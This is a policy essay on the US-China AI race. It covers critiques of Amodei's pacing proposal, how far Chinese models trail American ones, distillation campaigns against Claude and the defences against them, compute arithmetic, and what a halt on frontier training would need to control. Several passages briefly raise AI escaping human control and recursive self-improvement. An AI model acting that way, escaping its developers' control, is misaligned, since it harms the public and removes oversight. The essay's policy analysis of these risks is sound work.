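Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much, or for how long. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival had more AI in its factories and a better robotics industry. To dominate anyone with drones, a country needs minerals, factories, trained soldiers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield, and a better model provides none of these directly.

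Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China would control its own. This is unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and he discusses military domination only for the case in which they keep it. But Bauschard has a good point that America's lead wouldn't protect anybody if American companies could also lose control of their AI.

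Gilad Abiri goes further and argues that hurrying makes a country less safe even while it is ahead, and that it trades permanent risks for temporary benefits. In the next few years, weaker oversight would leave the country more exposed to hacking and AI-generated propaganda. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments that had dismantled their checks on DNA orders and dangerous models would be unable to stop them. In the long run, the race would push developers to release AGI they can't control.

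These dangers come from a country's own AI as well as its rival's, so staying ahead doesn't remove them. They are a reason for rules, but they aren't a reason to stop caring who leads. A government could check DNA orders strictly and still want its developers to be ahead, and many of the rules Abiri defends would hardly slow a frontier developer.

### Is China trying to get there first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that many who warn about China profit from the warning.

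The article in Transformer, by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the 2025 Action Plan.

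A warning about China can be true even if it benefits the people giving it, so the evidence about China matters more than their motives. In August 2025 China's government published its main AI strategy, the AI+ plan, which aims to spread AI through industry and daily life. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke says the plan doesn't mention AGI but that the government understands AGI's importance. Writing in The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close.

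Spending supports the same conclusion. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan puts the combined 2026 AI budgets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Chinese developers have concentrated on cheap models, wide use, and robots and cars, partly because they can't get enough chips to compete on computing power. Transformer adds that Beijing hasn't tried to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need.

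Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. A 2017 national plan set "general" AI as a research goal, the Beijing city government backed an institute for AGI in 2020, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The paper's weakest claim is that the AI+ plan is a commitment to AGI, which it infers from passages on large models and AI agents. But its case has gained support since. China's five-year plan of March 2026 was the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), though the plan mentions only exploring ways to develop it.

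China wants to be a leader in AI, but nobody has shown that its government is going all out to reach AGI first. That is reassuring about the government's present intentions, but much less so about what would happen if America stopped AI research, because Alibaba and DeepSeek could reach AGI without a national project, and the government could start one if it decided that AGI was near.

Chinese officials say America is forcing the AI contest on them. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xi told Trump people must keep AI under human control, and that the two agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. In September 2026 the government published a safety framework that mentions AI's "self-accelerating trend" and the possibility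 that AI could exceed human control. But Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said that Chinese companies might need to speed up before they could feel the risks that American companies describe.

### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start building its own. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to work. The Allies had no firm evidence of this until late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

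Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb program, and was the only scientist to leave for that reason. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

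The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable when the Manhattan Project began, because the Allies didn't know how far German research had progressed. But by the time they learned that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, the project had acquired other purposes, and a race to AGI could do the same. Evidence that China isn't trying to build AGI first wouldn't necessarily persuade American companies to slow down, because they are also competing with each other.

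America's lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviets, helped by spies inside the American project, tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1945 America used its lead to destroy two cities in Japan, which couldn't retaliate. The lead gave America much less influence over the Soviet Union, which installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. America had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and no wish to start another war.

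### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to predict how many missiles it would soon be able to fire at the United States. They badly overestimated:

| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| American forecast of August 1958 for 1960 | 100 |
| American forecast of August 1958 for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
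| American estimate in September 1961, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Launchers actually ready for use in 1961 | About 4 |

The forecasters had counted the missiles Soviet factories could produce rather than the ones Soviet leaders had decided to build. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won, but within weeks of taking office his defence secretary told reporters that it didn't exist. By the end of 1961 the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles, and more missiles on submarines, so it was ahead. The supposed gap had nevertheless helped to start an arms race, and America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union tried to catch up by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than America did.

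Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek's new model caused American technology shares to plunge, and commentators called it a Sputnik moment. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from past trends. Leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely, so the paper recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out how far China has progressed.

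AI is harder to count than missiles because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. But anyone can test a model once its developer has released it, whereas the Soviets never let Americans test their missiles. Outsiders know least about the models that developers keep to themselves.

### Six months behind, or five years

A country six months behind is in danger only under demanding conditions. A country five years behind has much more to fear:

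| | Six months behind is dangerous if | Five years behind is dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Self-improvement accelerates so sharply that the leader gets many times more capable before the follower arrives | AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace |
| Use | The leader can do the harm with software alone, as in hacking, because it has no time to build much else | The leader puts AI into its factories, laboratories and armed forces |
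| Defence | The follower can't repair its systems, retaliate or copy the leader in time | The follower can't buy or copy nearly as good AI for years |

In both cases the leader must also be able to control its AI. If it can't, the follower is in danger no matter how close behind it is, and catching up would only add another source of the same danger.

If a country with nuclear weapons fell six months behind in AI, the most plausible danger would be hacking. Hackers could seriously damage its power grid or steal military secrets, but it could still retaliate. To conquer it, the leading country would have to disarm it within those six months, which would probably require superintelligence.

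A country five years behind in December 2026 would be working with models from before ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The damage would depend on how much AI speeds up economic growth. If AI added two percentage points a year, a country that went without it for five years would end up about 9% poorer than it could have been, a large but survivable loss. If it added ten points, the country would end up about 37% poorer, which is roughly how far China's economy now trails America's at market exchange rates. Military strength can't easily make up for a loss of that size.

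A five-year lag is also much less likely, because a country can usually copy, buy or download something close to the best AI within a year. For that to happen, the country would have to stop its own developers for years and refuse foreign models, or a rival would have to cut it off from both chips and models.

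## How much of its lead a country would lose by slowing down

Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that lead is "only six to nine months" and that "every month counts". Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. Their answers depend on how much of it comes from computing power and how much of China's progress comes from following America closely.

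### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, then measures how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model has reached. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Government evaluators have made narrower comparisons with similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. The American and British governments jointly assessed it as closer to six months behind in hacking ability,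 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

The gap on any one day can mislead, because companies release models every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the testing company Artificial Analysis' index but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months, now that Washington has restricted chip rentals and American companies have made distillation harder.

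Comparisons like these date a model by its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this, bringing it to about nine months.

These estimates are also backward-looking. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the second, which is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. China could take longer than seven months to catch up, because if an American company stops, Chinese companies will no longer have new models from it to learn from.

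### What Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind, and calls the practice drafting. Distillation is only one form of it.

Sometimes a follower mainly needs to know that something works. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, many outsiders assumed it relied on an elaborate technique such as the tree searches used in game-playing programs. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which got similar results with fairly plain reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* that R1 had more or less proved how o1 worked, which OpenAI hadn't published.

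Knowing what works also saves a follower money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million going to the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments, which a follower doesn't have to repeat if it already knows the results.

The leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for practice environments, which are simulated tasks that models learn from by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same products more widely, and for far less, a few months later. Chinese researchers can also learn from American blog posts and industry gossip, and spies can steal companies' secrets.

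Distillation saves compute as well. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These techniques take a lot of compute because the model has to find solutions for itself. A developer who copies the finished model's solutions skips that search. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its strongest one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers.

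### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on coding. Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a violation of contract. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba.

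CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can choose its questions to pick up the skills it wants. Coding is an obvious target because a developer can check copied code by running it. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice, with Beijing's encouragement. Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

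Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to catch attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and it may lose 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

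Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around this. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. When Claude works as a coding agent, the customer can still see steps such as editing a file or running a test. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to be enough, because they don't remove the reason to copy.

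### What sixteen times the compute is worth

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that America had about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. A later IFP estimate, which ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use, is that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should put China about 13 months behind. It estimates that distillation cuts that gap by about half, or six and a half months. Chinese companies would need four times as many chips to gain as much from hardware.

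A lead in compute can be converted into a lead in months. Suppose a developer has a sixteenth of the leader's compute. It can build today's best model once more chips and better methods have together raised its effective compute 16-fold. If that takes 13 months, its effective compute must be growing about 13-fold a year.

The evidence for the six-and-a-half-month estimate is thin. IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which a developer copied its own model. Subtracting the estimate from 13 months gives almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI observes, which would mean that nothing else, such as cheap datasets or borrowed methods, helps Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole saves them more than six and a half months.

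IFP's August figures don't quite fit its later ones either. In August, IFP cited an American industry estimate that credited distillation with about seven months. Adding that to the eight-month lead gives 15 months for a tenfold advantage in compute, which is more than IFP later gave for a sixteenfold advantage.

The size of the compute advantage also depends on which companies are counted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a case in which America as a whole has five times China's compute, and still expects China to be only three to six months behind. One reason is that both countries divide their chips among many companies. If Beijing pooled its companies' chips, the largest Chinese project could have several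 times as much compute as any Chinese project has now.

Some people who work on AI models doubt that distillation matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes it as a useful head start in teaching a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress. *How distillation is used today* (Lambert) argues that Chinese developers can't afford to use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, and wouldn't gain much if they could. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* found that the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February probably had very mixed effects.

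If the doubters are right, Chinese developers have stayed within seven months of America largely through their own work, and having 16 times the compute gives a lead of about seven months rather than 13. Stopping distillation would then do little to lengthen America's lead. But slowing down would shorten that lead by less than IFP's figures imply, because the compute America gave up would have been contributing less to it.

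### The price of a cut

If 16 times the compute is worth a lead of 13 months, each of the four doublings in that advantage is worth about 3.25 months. A law that made American companies halve the compute they use to build better models would reduce their advantage from 16 times to eight times, and the lead due to compute alone from 13 months to 9.75. A cut of three quarters would reduce that lead to 6.5 months.

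Chinese developers would still be copying, but it is unclear how much of a shorter lead this would erase. Copying might halve whatever lead there was, or it might gain them a fixed six and a half months, as if they had extra chips.

| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
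| No cut | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

A fixed six and a half months is probably too pessimistic for America, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI researchers that distilling Claude would at best let them keep closing the gap with America, and that it would be hard to truly surpass America that way. He banned them from distilling other companies' models. So a cut of a half would probably leave America a public lead of three to five months, and a cut of three quarters would leave between zero and about three months. If the doubters are right about distillation, each halving would shorten the lead by less than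 two months, and even the larger cut would leave about three and a half months.

These estimates assume that every doubling of compute adds the same number of months of lead, that Chinese compute keeps growing as before, and that American companies use their remaining compute as well as they used the full amount. They also assume a single cut. If American companies instead could never exceed a set amount of compute while China's doubled every year, America would lose another three and a quarter months of lead each year.

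Ordinary safety rules would reduce a country's lead by far less than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of people worried about AI safety would affect the race by 1% or 2%. By the same arithmetic, losing 2% of its compute would shorten America's lead by about three days.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

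ChinaTalk considers two ways America might act alone. In one, the government limits what companies put into new models, by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for testing.

Delaying releases might not shorten the real lead at all. Suppose the lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, with two of those months coming from models that companies haven't yet released, and a law makes companies hold every model for another six months. If Chinese developers didn't rely on American releases at all, they would stay nine months behind the best American models but only one month behind the best publicly available ones. If they relied on those releases completely, they would fall 15 months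 behind the best American models and stay seven months behind the best public ones. The actual result would probably be somewhere in between, since learning from American releases seems to account for a good part of Chinese progress but not all of it.

A delay could make China look as though it had nearly caught up when it had actually lost ground. It also would not reduce the risk from a dangerous model that a company is already using internally.

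American companies would lose sales during a delay, though their Chinese rivals might not gain them. DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so American cloud companies could sell access to Chinese models even if the Chinese developers couldn't.

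Under IFP's version of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into safety research or into applying the AI it already has. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. Amodei's proposal is closer to ChinaTalk's limits on inputs. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

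IFP wants to lengthen America's lead before using any of it to slow down. One of its criteria for new policies is that they shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes the same criterion. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and better protection for model weights. It says tighter controls could raise America's advantage in compute from ten times to well over 100 times, and that in the best case all the measures together could extend the lead to more than two years. If the compute advantage reached 100 times, American companies could give up nine tenths of their compute and still have the tenfold advantage that IFP said they had in August.

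Restricting China's access to chips would be difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in a syndicated story, republished by NDTV, that any attempt would be a matter of degree. Beijing might restrict rare earths, and Chan noted that American data centres also need many Chinese components.

It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy people who want to get further ahead before slowing down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. Qian thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more from anxiety than from measurements, and could become a permanent excuse not to regulate.

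### Reasons the loss could be larger

The arithmetic is least reliable if AI starts to greatly speed up AI research. Suppose automation doubled the pace of progress in China while an American law banned it. Chinese developers would gain a month on American ones every month, erasing a nine-month lead in nine months. They would first need enough compute to run the experiments and AI good enough to do the research, which American companies will have sooner. But a ban on automated research could shrink America's lead far more than an equal cut in compute.

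Faster AI progress everywhere would also shrink America's lead in months, even if nobody slowed down. If chips and methods together improved 170-fold a year instead of 13-fold, having 16 times the compute would put America six and a half months ahead instead of 13. Each month would bring twice as much progress, so America would be just as far ahead in ability, but it would have half as long to notice a problem and fix it.

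According to IFP, it wasn't clear as of August that automation had sped up progress in general. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up, starting with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speedup.

Chinese chips could improve too, and doubling China's compute would reduce America's lead as much as halving America's own. America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, but replacing American hardware will take years. A slowdown of a few months would probably end before Chinese factories could take much advantage of it, but a five-year slowdown might not.

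Researchers and investors might leave as well. Most leading AI researchers worldwide earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them now stay in China to work. American companies that couldn't give their researchers much compute might find it harder to keep them. Investors who are funding data centres in the hope of much better models might also spend less if the law postponed those models, which would shrink America's compute by more than the law required. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

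If America slowed down or cut off access to its models, Chinese companies would also have to do more of their own research, and some might get better at it. AI Under Heaven cites the historian Chris Miller's account of the Soviet chip industry, which stayed permanently behind because its managers told engineers to copy American chips exactly. But Chinese companies would have much less compute for experiments, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect companies short of compute to find better methods faster than those with plenty.

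## What stopping AI research would have to control

A country that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. People who say AI research cannot be stopped make a broader claim, that it would continue even if governments agreed to stop it. AI research requires chips, electricity, skilled people, data and knowledge of methods, and to stop it governments would have to keep at least one of these from everyone. Whether they could depends on how many people or organizations have it, how easy it is to detect, and how quickly those who lost access could replace it.

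### Chips

Very few companies can make an AI chip. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which can weigh 165 tons each, print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

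| Step | Who controls it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Making the most advanced AI processors | TSMC (mostly in Taiwan) | Nearly all |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use in late 2025 |
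| Owning the chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| China's own AI chips | Huawei | Less than 4% of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, measured in compute |

The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives TSMC a smaller share because it covers all contract chipmaking, including older chips that nobody would use to train a frontier model.

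The biggest chip owners hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies in the table had 63% of it in early 2024. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million. A government that watched only those five developers would probably miss more than half of the world's AI compute.

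China is the one country trying to build its own version of the whole chain. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million, according to Epoch AI. Many of Huawei's chips have relied on foreign processors and memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. The Chinese company CXMT had 9% of the market for ordinary memory chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but stacking them into HBM is harder. If Huawei had to use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

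Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He considers new chips much easier to track than the ones companies have already sold.

### Data centres, people, data and methods

A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images and the size of its cooling equipment. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI finds that the record for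 the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the most important sites are becoming easier to spot.

Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers can move to another country and take their knowledge with them. Watching them would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

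Data is harder to classify. Anyone can collect text from the internet, but developers now pay billions of dollars for specially prepared examples and tasks, and a few vendors sell much of it. One of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author, Anson Ho, suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Cutting off the vendors would hurt developers for a while, but developers could then distil the models they already have. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was distilled from and took 3% of the compute to train.

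Methods are the least controllable of all. Researchers publish many of them, and rivals soon work out others, as DeepSeek did with o1's.

### Four things a halt could mean

People who argue about whether AI research can be stopped often have different halts in mind:

| What stops | What governments would have to control |
|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Large clusters of advanced chips |
| Growth in compute | A few chip and memory makers, and China's factories |
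| AI systems doing AI research | What people run on the chips they already have |
| All AI research | Everyone with a computer and some training |

Frontier training runs are the part of AI research that governments could most plausibly stop. Under Barnett's proposal, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and send new chips only to those centres. People could keep using existing models. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous one.

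Governments could stop the growth of compute by halting the production of AI chips, without entering a data centre. The companies that control the main choke points in production are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and China would have to restrain its own chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone is adding more than that in 2026, so a halt would have a large effect. But all the existing chips could still be used to train new models.

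A ban on AI-run AI research would need much closer supervision. An AI agent improving a training program looks much like an agent improving any other program, and it runs on the same chips that serve customers. The reason to attempt such a ban is that this research might accelerate quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a model in which AI at the level of top human experts does research ten times as fast as AI that can only automate coding, using the same compute. At full speed, the first half of the path between those two levels takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These numbers are either assumed or derived from assumptions, but Amodei's proposed speed limit addresses the same worry about acceleration.

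The claim that AI research cannot be stopped is nearly right for a ban on all AI research. A student can train a small model on a laptop, and much of the theory is mathematics and statistics that people use for other things. No government could enforce such a ban without watching its entire population.

Stopping large training runs is the easiest kind of halt, and restricting research is the hardest. Barnett thinks that stopping large runs for more than a few months would also require some restrictions on research, because better methods would make smaller runs dangerous. He would restrict only work that makes AI more capable in general or helps people train models across scattered sites. These limits would be far narrower than a ban on all AI research, but they would still restrict ideas.

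### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. Neither law forbids anything merely because a model exceeds its threshold. A halt would turn such a threshold into a limit. This is attractive because a developer can calculate the total before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

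If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, and a run of 10^25 takes about 3,200. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their compute has been growing fivefold a year.

The trouble is that operations are only a rough guide to ability. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method doubles efficiency, a developer can use half as many operations and get an equally capable model. When the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, the time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is

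1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess for g was 10, so a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 10^25 a year later. He gave an 80% chance that g was between 2 and 50. The same drop would take three years and four months if g were 2, and seven months if it were 50.

Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives 1.6 for better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. A study of 231 language models found that the compute needed for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses that figure and shows that the cost of running models, adjusted for better hardware, has fallen at a similar rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress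 Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model so far to have reached each score on Artificial Analysis' index.

The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before smaller clusters could train a model that needs 10^26 operations today. The 750-chip column is roughly the compute threshold above which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 10^25 operations are enough after | 750 H100s can train it in three months after | 8 H100s can train it in three months after |
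|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.9 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 2.7 | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 11 months | 2 years |

At Ho's rate, a compute ceiling would have to drop tenfold every year to keep blocking the same models, and within four years inspectors would be looking for single machines. At the slowest rate, a halt could last a decade before it became that intrusive. Monitoring far more compute from the start than the first ceiling requires, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends, would delay the problem.

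None of these estimates is very reliable. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and Ho reports that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argues one of Ho's estimates could be up to nine times too high. Old tests also become too easy, a problem that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It found faster gains than earlier work had, though the results were broadly consistent.

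Chips also improve, but much more slowly. Epoch finds that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

### Ways around a ceiling on training

A developer under a ceiling on training compute could compensate by letting its model use more compute on each answer, as today's reasoning models do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites researchers' estimate that training a model with 10 to 100 times more compute can cut the compute needed to run it about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference by using three to ten times as much on every answer. That would be ruinous for a company with a billion users, but a secret military project that needed only a few thousand good answers could easily afford it. The ceiling would therefore restrain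 commercial developers more than the people governments fear most.

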